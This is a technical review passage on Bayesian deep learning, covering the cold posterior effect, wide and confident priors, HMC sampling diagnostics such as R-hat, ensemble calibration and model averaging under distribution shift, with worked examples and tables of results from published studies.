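Wide priors produce confident networks before training. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) drew every weight of a ResNet-20 from a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. They repeated this for 100 networks and averaged each network's predicted class probabilities over the CIFAR-10 training images. A typical network put most of its probability on the same few classes for every image. Averaged over the 100 networks, the class probabilities were close to uniform.

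Here too, single draws are confident, but their average is uniform because the prior treats all ten output units alike, so each class is equally likely to be the one a network predicts. If each of 100 networks put all its probability on one random class, each class would get a mean probability of about 0.10, give or take 0.03.

Wenzel and colleagues concluded that this is a poor prior, because nobody believes that nearly all photographs show the same few things. Another common way of scaling the prior gave similar results. Wilson and Izmailov found in reply that tuning the prior's variance easily resolves the problem, according to *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022).

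The test also exposes a weakness in the second step of the wide-prior explanation. On 40,960 labels spread equally over ten classes, a network that gives "frog" a probability of 0.99 on every image and splits the rest evenly has a log-likelihood of about −251,000. A network that gives every class 0.1 has a log-likelihood of about −94,000. Typical confident draws from the prior therefore fit the data far worse than a network that has learned nothing. The networks that keep a reasonable posterior probability are a tiny and unusual part of the prior, and they need not be as confident as its typical draws.

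### Prior confidence and posterior confidence

Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, compared the two kinds of confidence directly. They varied both the width of a normal prior and the posterior temperature $T$, which changes the posterior to

$$p_T(w \mid D) \;\propto\; \bigl(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\bigr)^{1/T}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary posterior. A temperature below 1 gives a "cold" posterior, which concentrates on the networks with the highest posterior probability. For a normal prior, lowering the temperature to $T$ is equivalent to counting each training example $1/T$ times and multiplying the prior's variance by $T$.

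Marek and colleagues drew 16 independent ResNet-20 samples from each of 240 posteriors, one for every combination of 15 prior widths and 16 temperatures. The width of the prior fully determined the confidence of networks drawn from the prior but had almost no effect on posterior confidence. At $T = 1$, posterior confidence was low at every width. In a cold posterior, it could reach 99 percent even when networks drawn from the prior had a confidence near 10 percent, the minimum for ten classes.

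These results seem to contradict the wide-prior explanation, but the two papers used different set-ups:

| | Izmailov and colleagues | Marek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Eight held-out photographs | Training images for prior confidence; not stated for posterior confidence |
| Quantity | Each sample's probability for the true class | Mean confidence, without saying whether posterior confidence is that of the samples or of their average |
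| Data augmentation | None | Flips and crops |
| Sampler | HMC on the full training set | Stochastic-gradient HMC, a cheaper approximation that uses small batches |

The most important difference is probably augmentation. At each step, the sampler sees one random version of an image. Kapoor and colleagues worked out which posterior this produces in the long run. If there are $K$ equally likely versions $t_1(x), \dots, t_K(x)$ of each image, it is

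$$p_{\mathrm{aug}}(w \mid D) \;\propto\; p(w)\prod_{i}\prod_{j=1}^{K} p\bigl(y_i \mid t_j(x_i), w\bigr)^{1/K}$$

Each of an image's $K$ augmented versions counts as only $1/K$ of a label. If all versions are identical, their $K$ factors multiply to one full label and augmentation changes nothing. If the network's predictions for the different versions are unrelated, the original image gets only $1/K$ of a label, as if the likelihood had a temperature of $K$. Real augmentations fall somewhere in between. Kapoor and colleagues confirmed on CIFAR-10 that augmentation worsened the fit to the original training images over a wide range of temperatures. The posteriors that Marek and colleagues label $T = 1$ are therefore effectively warmer than the one Izmailov and colleagues sampled.

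The confidence may also be "low" only in comparison with 99 percent. In a related run at $T = 1$, the samples of Marek and colleagues classified 88 percent of the training images correctly. If their confidence was similar to their accuracy, it was no lower than the HMC samples' minimum mean confidence of 84.8 percent on test images. If the reported posterior confidence is for averages of 16 samples, the single samples may have been considerably more confident.

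The measurements can thus be reconciled, but the general argument from prior to posterior is weaker than it first appears. The cold posteriors show that the data can make networks confident without a confident prior, and those at $T = 1$ show that a confident prior is not enough, at least with augmentation. Varying the prior's width without augmentation and measuring each sample's confidence on held-out images could settle whether the prior contributed to the HMC samples' overconfidence, but neither paper reports such an experiment.

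### A prior on predictions

A prior over a network's predictions, rather than its weights, can raise posterior confidence. Kapoor and colleagues show why with a simplified calculation. Suppose that before training, every list of class probabilities for an image is equally likely, and that the images are independent. After one label, the mean probability of the correct class among $C$ classes is $2/(C+1)$, which is only 18 percent for ten classes and 2 percent for a hundred, even though the training data include the correct label.

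The uniform prior in this calculation is a Dirichlet distribution with concentration $\alpha = 1$. The Dirichlet is a standard distribution over lists of probabilities, and an $\alpha$ below 1 favours lists in which some probabilities are close to zero. The mean probability of the correct class then becomes

$$\frac{1+\alpha}{1+C\alpha}$$

For ten classes and $\alpha = 0.01$, this is 92 percent. Keeping the uniform prior and raising the likelihood to the power $1/T$ with $T = 0.01$ gives exactly the same figure, so by this measure a confident prior on predictions can replace a cold likelihood. These percentages are not predictions for real networks, which share weights between images.

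Marek and colleagues found that they could not use the Dirichlet distribution directly as a prior on a network's weights. Its density grows without limit as any class probability approaches zero, and a network can push a probability towards zero for ever by increasing one output bias. The total probability is then infinite, and a sampler's weights diverge. Their DirClip prior stops the growth by clipping each log-probability at a value $v$, such as −10 or −50:

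$$\log p(\hat y) = \sum_{k=1}^{C} (\alpha - 1)\,\max(\log \hat y_k,\, v) + \text{constant}$$

They applied this term to the prediction for every training image and combined it with a normal prior on the weights. Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 raised training accuracy from 88 to 99 percent and test accuracy from 89 to almost 94 percent, which nearly matched a cold posterior. The training figures are for single samples and the test figures are for an average of eight, so the gap between them does not show how much accuracy a single network loses on new images.

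When the sampler started from a random network, accuracy collapsed to 10 percent for $\alpha$ below 0.8. The prior favours extreme predictions regardless of the label, so if a network initially favours the wrong class, the prior can push it toward that class more strongly than the likelihood pushes it away. Marek and colleagues calculated that this cannot happen when $\alpha$ is above about $(C-2)/C$, which is 0.8 for ten classes. For lower values, they started the sampler from a network that already classified every training image correctly.

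DirClip also favors predictions that give some class a tiny probability, even if they are not confident in any one class. With three classes and $\alpha = 0.01$, a prediction split almost evenly between two classes, with 0.00002 percent for the third, has about 300 times the prior density of a prediction with 99 percent on one class. On almost 10 percent of the test images, DirClip samples misclassified the image and gave the true class a probability below 0.00005, which samples from the cold posterior never did. DirClip therefore needed about 200 samples to reach a log-likelihood that the cold posterior reached with about 20. Making networks fit their training labels more closely does not determine how extreme their mistakes on new images will be.

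Marek and colleagues also designed a prior that directly favors confident predictions, with a density proportional to $(\max_k \hat y_k)^{1/T - 1}$. When the top class is correct, multiplying this prior by the ordinary likelihood gives exactly the cold likelihood. In practice, their samplers get stuck at confident wrong answers and cannot use this prior, but it supports interpreting a cold posterior as an approximation to an ordinary posterior with a confident prior.

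### The cold posterior effect

Researchers became interested in temperature because the ordinary posterior ($T = 1$) performed badly in some experiments. Wenzel and colleagues found that, for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the average at $T = 1$ did worse than a single network trained by SGD. Averages at temperatures below 0.1 did much better than at $T = 1$, and even at $T = 0.0001$ the average beat the SGD network. A text classifier on IMDB did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. They called this improvement at low temperatures the cold posterior effect. It is puzzling because, if the prior and likelihood are correct, no predictor should do better in expectation than the average at $T = 1$. When they tested small networks on data simulated from the prior, $T = 1$ was best.

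Their CIFAR-10 experiments used augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues reran the code with and without it, and with two kinds of normalization:

| Normalization | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Log loss, T = 1 | Log loss, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
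| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helped when the training images were augmented and hurt when they weren't, whichever normalization the network used. Augmentation improved accuracy by only about one point for the ordinary posterior ($T = 1$), but by six to nine points at $T = 0.1$. The comparison covered only two temperatures, so it can't rule out a small benefit from milder cooling without augmentation.

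Kapoor and colleagues tested their account of augmentation by changing the number of versions of each image, and the best temperatures followed the order their formula predicts. With flips alone, which give two versions, log loss was best at about $T = 1$. With crops, which give roughly 100 versions with or without flips, it was best between $T = 0.01$ and $T = 0.1$. AugMix, which combines many kinds of distortion, needed a temperature of 0.0001 or lower.

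They also argue that a standard classifier has no setting for how reliable the labels are. CIFAR-10 has few wrong labels, so the posterior should favour networks that fit nearly all the labels, and cooling is one way to achieve this. When they added wrong labels to the data, the best temperature changed with the amount of noise.

### Curated labels

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, traces the effect to how people build image datasets. Suppose that $S$ people label each image independently, and that the dataset includes only images on which they all agree. If a network with weights $w$ gives the probability that one person chooses label $y$, the probability that all $S$ choose it is

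$$p(y \mid x, w)^S$$

When $S$ people label an image independently and all agree, the likelihood of their agreement is the ordinary likelihood at a temperature of $1/S$. Agreement among ten people favours a network that gives the label a probability of 0.99 over one that gives it 0.9 by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.1 for a single person's label. A developer who treats the agreed label as one person's opinion therefore understates the evidence. The match with a lower temperature is not exact, because a full treatment would also account for the images that the dataset leaves out.

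Aitchison tested the theory in three ways:

- **More labels:** About 50 people had labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Networks trained on these images with the usual single labels benefited greatly from cooling. With all 50 labels, the benefit was far smaller.
- **Less curation:** In a collection of galaxy images, cooling helped much more when the dataset contained only the images with the most agreement. It still helped somewhat on a random selection.
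- **Wrong labels:** Adding random errors to CIFAR-10 labels removed the benefit of cooling and eventually reversed it.

The first test is less decisive than it looks because 50 labels make the likelihood about 50 times stronger, much as cooling does, as Aitchison acknowledges. The third test fits Kapoor and colleagues' account equally well. The rerun by Izmailov and colleagues is evidence against curation as the main cause, since cooling to 0.1 made predictions worse without augmentation, even though CIFAR-10 was just as curated. Curation could still have a smaller effect. For example, it might contribute to the HMC average's underconfidence, since a likelihood that understates how reliable the labels are would make the average less confident.

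The effect may have no single cause. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) separates the three explanations. Kapoor and colleagues cite its finding that the effect can appear without augmentation, for example when the training set is small. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues more generally that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only if the ordinary posterior underfits.

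*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compares several methods of approximating the posterior on three image datasets, without augmentation. The choice of method mattered far more than replacing the normal prior with one of three heavier-tailed priors, which changed little. Cooling helped most for methods that approximate the posterior by an independent normal distribution for each weight. According to earlier work that Cheng and colleagues cite, such approximations can overstate how much predictions vary, and cooling compensates for this. A benefit from cooling an approximate posterior is therefore weak evidence that the exact posterior needs cooling.

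### Cooling, single samples and disagreement

Cooling makes each sample fit the training data better and makes the samples more alike. Both changes are easy to calculate if the posterior is a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions. Cooling raises it to the power $1/T$, which multiplies the variance in every direction by $T$. The log posterior of a typical sample is $d/2$ below the peak at $T = 1$, and cooling reduces this gap to $Td/2$. At $T = 0.1$, the gap is a tenth as large, and the variance of the samples' predictions falls by about the same factor.

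Neural network posteriors have many peaks, so samples can still disagree at low temperature. Marek and colleagues started each sample from a different random network. As the temperature approaches zero, their method becomes ordinary training from separate starts, and the samples form a deep ensemble. A single chain that stays near one peak would instead produce almost identical networks, and averaging them would have almost no effect.

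Wenzel and colleagues considered whether cooling helps because it reduces disagreement between samples. On this hypothesis, predictions at $T = 1$ vary so much between samples that an average of a few dozen is unreliable. They rejected it after estimating that even unlimited samples would improve the average too little to explain the benefit of cooling.

Averaging also lowers confidence less when the samples disagree less. In the earlier example of seven near-certain samples against three, the average rises from 0.696 to 0.892 if cooling switches two of the three to the majority prediction. This helps an underconfident average, unless the samples now agree on the same mistakes. In HMC runs on IMDB without augmentation, Izmailov and colleagues found the best accuracy and log-likelihood at $T = 1$, but colder posteriors had a slightly lower ECE.

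## Number and quality of the posterior samples

The calibration proof applies to the average over the whole posterior. In practice, the average includes a limited number of networks, and the sampler may have drawn them from only part of the posterior. Even if every sample is an exact draw from the posterior, an average over only a few networks keeps some of their individual overconfidence.

### Small averages

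In the threshold example, every sample is certain, and the share $m$ of the posterior that favours label 1 is uniform between 0 and 1 across images. Suppose that $k$ of $S$ independent samples favour label 1, so that their average gives it a probability of $k/S$. The label is 1 with probability $m$, and the votes are evidence about $m$:

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid k) = \frac{\int_0^1 m \cdot m^k(1-m)^{S-k}\,dm}{\int_0^1 m^k(1-m)^{S-k}\,dm} = \frac{k+1}{S+2}$$

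If ten samples all predict label 1, their average gives it a probability of 100 percent, but the label is 1 in only 11 of 12 such cases, or 92 percent. With 100 unanimous samples, the label is 1 in 99 percent of cases. The average is overconfident unless the samples split evenly, and for an even number of samples its ECE is $1/(2(S+1))$.

| Samples | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy when all agree |
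|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 0.773 | 0.727 | 0.045 | 0.917 |
| 100 | 0.752 | 0.748 | 0.005 | 0.990 |
| 720 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.0007 | 0.999 |

Adding a second sample halves the calibration error without improving accuracy. Log loss takes more samples to recover. With ten samples, all of them agree on the wrong label for 1.5 percent of images, and the log loss is infinite each time. With 100 samples, this happens on 0.02 percent of images. Real networks never output a probability of exactly zero, but a few near-certain samples that are all wrong still produce a very large loss.

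Replacing $k/S$ with $(k+1)/(S+2)$ corrects an average over few samples only if $m$ is uniform. Suppose that the whole posterior is unanimous and right on 90 percent of images, and $m$ is uniform on the rest. Ten unanimous samples are then right 99.8 percent of the time, but the correction would lower their confidence to 92 percent, which is much too low.

Adding a randomly drawn sample to the average never raises its expected confidence, whatever the number of classes. An average of $S+1$ samples is also the mean of the $S+1$ smaller averages that each leave out a different sample. By the confidence inequality, its confidence is at most the mean confidence of those smaller averages.

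If the posterior is correct, confidence therefore starts too high and falls towards the right level as more samples are averaged. If the full average is underconfident, as the HMC average was, confidence falls past that level, and an average of a few samples may be better calibrated than one of hundreds. Holodnak and Wollaber (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Mode Exploration in Bayesian Model Averaging*, saw a similar pattern in ensembles of separately trained CIFAR-10 networks. In some cases the ECE was lowest with about three networks and then rose, although accuracy and the Brier score kept improving up to 16. A developer who chose the ensemble's size by ECE in those cases would lose accuracy. Rescaling the larger ensemble's averaged probabilities could improve calibration while keeping that accuracy.

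### Sampling error and correlated samples

An average over few samples is also noisy on each image. If the samples are independent and each gives a probability of 0 or 1, the standard error of the average is $\sqrt{m(1-m)/S}$. At $m = 0.7$ this is 0.145 for 10 samples, 0.046 for 100 and 0.017 for 720. With 10 samples, the average ranks the wrong class first about 5 percent of the time and ties about 10 percent of the time. Samples with less extreme probabilities have a smaller variance, so these figures are upper limits for a given $m$.

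Samples from one chain are not independent, because each starts from the weights of the one before. If $\rho_t$ is the correlation between predictions $t$ samples apart, $S$ samples are worth about

$$S_{\text{eff}} = \frac{S}{1 + 2\sum_{t \ge 1} \rho_t}$$

independent ones. Suppose the correlation shrinks by a constant factor with each further sample. If neighbouring samples have a correlation of 0.5, then 720 samples are worth 240, and the standard error at $m = 0.7$ rises from 0.017 to 0.030. If the correlation is 0.9, they are worth only 38, and the standard error is 0.074.

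Izmailov and colleagues used very long HMC trajectories to keep this correlation low. On a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\alpha$, the particle oscillates with period $2\pi\alpha$. After a quarter of a period, its position depends only on the random initial push, not on where it started. They therefore set the trajectory length to $\pi\alpha/2$. For $\alpha$ they used the prior's standard deviation, because most weights varied about as much under the posterior as under the prior. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 0.00001, this gives the 70,248 steps per trajectory of the main experiment. Longer trajectories gave better accuracy and log-likelihood in their tests, but a neural network's posterior is not Gaussian, so some correlation must remain.

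Rejected moves also reduce the number of different networks. In a short test at the same step size, the average acceptance probability was 72 percent. At that rate, about 520 of the 720 samples would be new networks and the rest would be repeats.

### Comparing the chains

The usual check on a sampler is to start several chains in different places and see whether they end up with the same distribution. The $\hat R$ statistic ("R-hat") does this for one number at a time, such as a single weight or the probability of "cat" for one image. For $M$ chains of $N$ samples, let $W$ be the average variance within a chain and $B/N$ the variance of the chains' means. Izmailov and colleagues computed

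$$\hat R = \frac{M+1}{M}\cdot\frac{\hat\sigma_+^2}{W} - \frac{N-1}{MN}, \qquad \hat\sigma_+^2 = \frac{N-1}{N}\,W + \frac{B}{N}$$

The value is close to 1 if the chains' means differ little compared with the variation within each chain, and clearly larger if the chains are stuck in different regions.

About 91 percent of the values for the predicted probabilities were below 1.1 on CIFAR-10, and 98 percent were on the IMDB film reviews. Most individual weights also had small values, but some had values so large that, according to Izmailov and colleagues, the chains were clearly sampling from different distributions over the weights.

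An $\hat R$ of 1.1 still allows the chains to differ widely in a prediction. Suppose that three chains of 240 samples each give a class average probabilities of 0.58, 0.70 and 0.82, and that each sample's probability is near 0 or 1. $\hat R$ is then 1.09, which passes, although the average of 240 independent samples would typically differ from the true value by only 0.03. The 9 percent of probabilities that fail also matter more than such a small share normally would. Each image has ten probabilities, so the failures come from at least 900 of the 10,000 test images, and these may well be the images on which the average is least certain.

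In *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*, a discussion on the forum for the Stan language, participants criticised the threshold of 1.1 as lax, citing 1.05 from the documentation of Stan's R interface and 1.01 from newer research. That comparison overstates the difference, because Stan's statistic is the square root of a variance ratio and the formula above has no square root. On Stan's scale, 1.1 becomes about 1.05, which meets the R interface's standard but not the stricter 1.01.

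Izmailov and colleagues also compared the average of one chain with the average of the other two. The two averages ranked the same class first on 94.0 percent of the test images. The total variation distance between them, which is the probability that one prediction would have to move between classes to match the other, averaged 0.074. Independent samples should agree better than that, since chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.02 on an image where 85 percent of near-certain samples favour one class and the rest another. Pooling the chains also raised accuracy by about one percentage point, which is more than one would expect if each chain covered the whole posterior well.

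### Did HMC cover the posterior?

One criticism of the experiment is that good mixing of the predictions does not show that the chains visited the posterior's regions in the right proportions. Many weights can produce the same function, and simple functions tend to occupy more of the weight space than complicated ones. Chains that spend too much time in small regions would oversample networks that generalise badly.

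$\hat R$ can't rule this out because it compares the chains with one another and not with the posterior. Suppose the networks in a region with 90 percent of the posterior mass predict "cat", and those in a region with the other 10 percent predict "dog". If every chain drew half its samples from each region, the chains would agree and $\hat R$ would be close to 1, but the average would give "cat" a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.9.

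However, correctly implemented HMC would not behave this way if its chains jumped between the regions often. The acceptance rule balances moves between the regions, so in this example a chain in the small region is nine times as likely to leave it at each step as a chain in the large one. A chain that crosses often therefore spends about the right share of its time in each region. More plausibly, the chains cross rarely, or none of the three finds some region with a lot of probability. The large $\hat R$ values for some weights are consistent with rare crossings.

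Izmailov and colleagues care mostly about predictions because users need the weights only to make them. This is a good reason not to demand perfect mixing of the weights. A layer of 16 interchangeable units has about 21 trillion equivalent orderings, and visiting only one of them does not affect the predictions. But the chains may still not have visited regions with different predictions in proportion to their posterior probability. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that sampling can never rule out an undiscovered region that holds most of the probability.

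In the forum discussion, co-author Matthew Hoffman went further, saying he was not sure that anyone, including his own group, had drawn an unbiased sample from such a posterior. He pictures the posterior as a shell of finely veined marble. The prior confines the weights to the shell, and the veins are the settings that classify nearly all the training examples correctly and with high confidence. If the ordering of the hidden units were the only obstacle, he argued, the weights would mix badly but the predictions would mix perfectly, and that was not quite what his group found. He also pointed out that $\hat R$ for the weights is easy to improve artificially. A sampler could legitimately reorder the hidden units at random after every step, which would improve the statistic without changing the predictions.

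The criticism is also based on the mistaken belief that the paper found Bayesian averages to generalise worse than networks trained by SGD, which would be strong evidence of faulty sampling. On clean test images, the HMC average was in fact about six points more accurate than an SGD network. The average did worse on heavily corrupted images, and single HMC samples did worse than SGD networks. But Bayesian theory guarantees the best expected predictions only for the average, and only on data that fit the model's assumptions.

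Incomplete coverage of the posterior casts more doubt on the average's calibration than on that of its members. If the chains missed regions whose networks disagree with the rest, the true average would be less confident than the measured one. If they took too many samples from regions with poor networks, the true average might be more accurate and more confident. The single samples were measured to be overconfident, although networks that the chains did not visit could differ.

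### One region or several

With a limited number of samples, it matters where they come from. Suppose a sampler draws $n$ networks from each of $R$ regions, chosen at random according to their posterior probability. If the predictions have variance $V_w$ within regions and $V_b$ between them, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{V_b}{R} + \frac{V_w}{Rn}$$

More samples from the same region shrink only the second term. If each sample is 0 or 1 and $m = 0.7$, the total variance is 0.21. If half of that variance is between regions, ten samples from one region give a standard error of 0.34, and a hundred reduce it only to 0.33. One sample from each of ten regions gives 0.145.

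For HMC the distinction is less sharp, because a single chain can move between networks with quite different predictions. Izmailov and colleagues found that, for the same total computation, two or three chains were only slightly better than one. Methods that need less computation usually stay close to where they started, so the number of regions matters much more for them.

Holodnak and Wollaber tested this on CIFAR-10 with three network architectures. Training more networks from new random starts improved the Brier score every time. Keeping ten versions of each network from its last epochs (passes through the training data) was hardly better than keeping one. Bayesian sampling of the final layer alone also added little. They concluded that these simple methods had failed to produce varied networks within a region, not that exploring a region is useless.

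A larger study found that local samples can even hurt. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, trained 30 networks for each of five combinations of dataset and architecture, covering images, text and molecules. They then fitted an approximate posterior around each network and compared ensembles of plain networks with ensembles that also averaged over these local posteriors. Besides SWAG, they used the Laplace method, which puts a bell-shaped distribution on the final layer's weights, and a "normalizing flow", which bends that distribution into a more flexible shape. The table gives each method's average rank by ECE, where 1 is the best of five:

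| Members | 1 network | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain networks | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Networks with averaged weights | 4.1 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| SWAG | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Laplace, final layer | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Laplace with normalizing flow | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

Adding local samples around a single network improved calibration. But among ensembles of five or more networks, those without local samples ranked best for calibration, and by ten networks they also ranked best for log loss. This can't be explained by too few local samples, since the gains had levelled off at 200. A likely reason is that averaging over separate networks already removes the overconfidence, and local samples then lower confidence further. The local samples came from crude approximations of the region around each network, so the result does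 not show that accurate samples would do harm.

### Samplers of 2025 and 2026

More accurate local samples have done better. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that sampling has become practical for networks with millions of weights. They collect results from three studies, including these:

| Network and data | Weights sampled | Compared with | Measure | Comparison | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
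| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11 million | Deep ensemble | Log loss | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Deep ensemble | Log loss | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | One network | Log loss | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | One network | Calibration error | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3, English text | 218 million of 8 billion | One network | Loss | 4.20 | 4.40 |

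Sommer and Rügamer describe sampling as consistently equal or superior to its rivals, but for the language model it gave a slightly worse loss on English text, although it was better at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Only the 73-million-weight network has a direct measure of calibration, and there the comparison is with a single network, which any reasonable average of overconfident networks should beat.

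The calibration figures come from *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics* (Paulin, Whalley and colleagues, 2024). Its sampler moves a particle as HMC does, but uses a small batch of data at each step and skips the acceptance test. It goes through the batches in one order and then in reverse, which cancels much of the resulting error. Halving the step size cuts the remaining bias to about a quarter, at least under assumptions that hold near a single peak of the posterior.

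The 73-million-weight network was trained for 30 epochs and then sampled for 60, without data augmentation, and this was repeated four times. The single network in the comparison uses the average of the weights from the last eight epochs of training. Averaging works here because those weights all lie in one region. The single network's accuracy was 89.4 percent, and that of the average over samples was 89.8 percent. Since the accuracies are almost equal, most of the improvement in log loss must come from better probabilities. The calibration error of 0.005 is an "adaptive" one, which uses bins with equal numbers of cases and covers all classes. Most of the ten probabilities for an image are close to zero and have small errors, so this figure is not comparable with the HMC average's ECE of 0.059.

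These networks are not samples from the full posterior. Paulin and colleagues replaced the posterior density $e^{-f(w)}$ with

$$\exp\Bigl(-f(w) - \frac{\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\Bigr)$$

where $w^*$ are the trained network's averaged weights and $\rho$ is 0.14. The extra term works like a leash that holds every sample near $w^*$. In a similar experiment on pictures of clothing, $\hat R$ for the training loss was close to 1, but it compared chains on the same leash and so provides no evidence about other regions.

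They ran the sampler around separately trained networks to cover several regions. On clothing, faces and chest X-rays, these ensembles were clearly better calibrated than plain ensembles of the same size, contrary to what Jordahn and colleagues found. The quality of the local samples may explain the difference. The sampled ensembles also ran longer, with 40 epochs of sampling after 20 of training.

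*Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026) provides the two deep-ensemble comparisons in the table. Its sampler moves a particle at constant speed, and the gradient changes only the particle's direction. Random differences between batches supply the noise that other samplers add deliberately. This noise is stronger for some weights than for others, which distorts the distribution of the samples, so the sampler rescales each weight by a running estimate of its noise. Each chain starts from a separately trained network.

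Sommer and colleagues checked the method on ten-dimensional distributions with known answers. On a bell-shaped distribution with uneven noise, rescaling cut a standardised measure of squared bias from 0.245 to 0.038, but a sampler without batch noise reached 0.0001, so the rescaled samples were still not exact. Achieving a lower log loss than a deep ensemble is therefore evidence that the method predicts well, not that its samples represent the posterior accurately.

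### What sampling costs

The HMC run used 512 of Google's TPU chips and took about an hour per CIFAR-10 sample. Paulin and colleagues reached about the same accuracy with 90 passes through the training data, compared with HMC's 60 million. Their sampler had the advantage of a far larger network and 50,000 training images instead of 40,960, but these advantages do not come close to explaining a more than 600,000-fold difference in the number of passes.

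Sommer and Rügamer state that sampling used to take 10 or 100 times as much compute as training and now takes roughly the same amount, once training has found a starting point for each chain. In the experiments of Paulin and colleagues, sampling took about twice as much compute as training. Covering several regions multiplies the compute needed for both training and sampling, though the chains can run in parallel.

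Part of the saving comes from not trying to explore the whole posterior. Sommer and Rügamer concede that nobody can guarantee convergence with a realistic budget, so they treat sampling as another approximation. They also reject the usual $\hat R$ checks for neural networks, which are uninformative on the weights because different weights can give the same function, and which can favor chains that are too similar when applied to the predictions.

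Prediction now takes the larger share of computation, because every stored network has to process every new input. According to Sommer and Rügamer, this can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as using one network. They advise against thinning (keeping only every tenth sample, for example) and prefer to store all samples and later compress them into a smaller, more informative set.

Whether thinning is wasteful depends on the correlation between samples. If neighbouring predictions have a correlation of 0.9, the full set of 720 samples is equivalent to 38 independent ones, and keeping every tenth sample leaves 72 that are equivalent to 35. Prediction then takes a tenth of the compute, and the standard error rises by only 4 percent. If the samples are independent, the same thinning more than triples the standard error.

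## Averaging on corrupted and shifted images

Drawing more posterior samples cannot correct a mistake that all of them make. If every sampled network classifies an image of a cat as a dog with confidence 0.99, their average does too. Shared mistakes are a particular risk under distribution shift, because all the networks may have learned to rely on a feature that no longer indicates the class.

### Scattered and shared errors

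In the table below, five samples classify five images into two classes. Every sample has a confidence of 0.9 and gets four of the five images right. Each number is the probability that a sample gives to the true class of an image.

| Image | Scattered errors | Average | Shared errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 |
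| 3 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 |

When the samples make errors on different images, the average gets every image right, and log loss falls from 0.54 to 0.30. When they make the same errors, the average is identical to each sample and just as overconfident, with 80 percent accuracy at a confidence of 0.9.

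The squared error shows how much averaging can achieve. Let a sample's error on an image be 1 minus the probability it gives to the true class. Let $v$ be the mean squared error of a sample, and $c$ the mean product of two different samples' errors on the same image. The mean squared error of an average of $S$ samples is then

$$\frac{v}{S} + \Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{S}\Bigr)c$$

With more samples, this approaches $c$, the part of the error that the samples share. In the table, $v$ is 0.17 in both cases, but $c$ is 0.042 for the scattered errors and 0.17 for the shared ones.

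Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) tested networks on a misleading feature of this kind in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. They used a version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in which ten pixels indicate the label of every training image but not of the test images.

| Predictor | Accuracy, fully connected | Log loss | Accuracy, convolutional | Log loss |
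|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained network | 88.70% | 0.527 | 48.63% | 2.206 |
| Deep ensemble of 10 | 88.73% | 0.527 | 72.99% | 1.041 |
| HMC average | 90.83% | 0.598 | 64.27% | 1.326 |

Averaging ten fully connected networks barely raised accuracy, so these networks probably all made the same mistakes. The convolutional networks relied more on the ten pixels, but averaging them raised accuracy by 24 points, so their errors must have differed a good deal.

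### Corrupted CIFAR-10 images

CIFAR-10-C contains the CIFAR-10 test images corrupted by noise, blur, weather effects or digital artefacts, each at five intensities. Izmailov and colleagues used 16 of these corruptions to test networks they had trained or sampled on clean images. They included two approximations to the posterior that need less computation than HMC. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) takes small gradient steps on batches of data, adds random noise to each step and skips HMC's acceptance test. Mean-field variational inference fits an independent normal distribution to each weight.

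| Predictor | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC average | 89.64% | 70.91 ± 0.93% | 18.7 |
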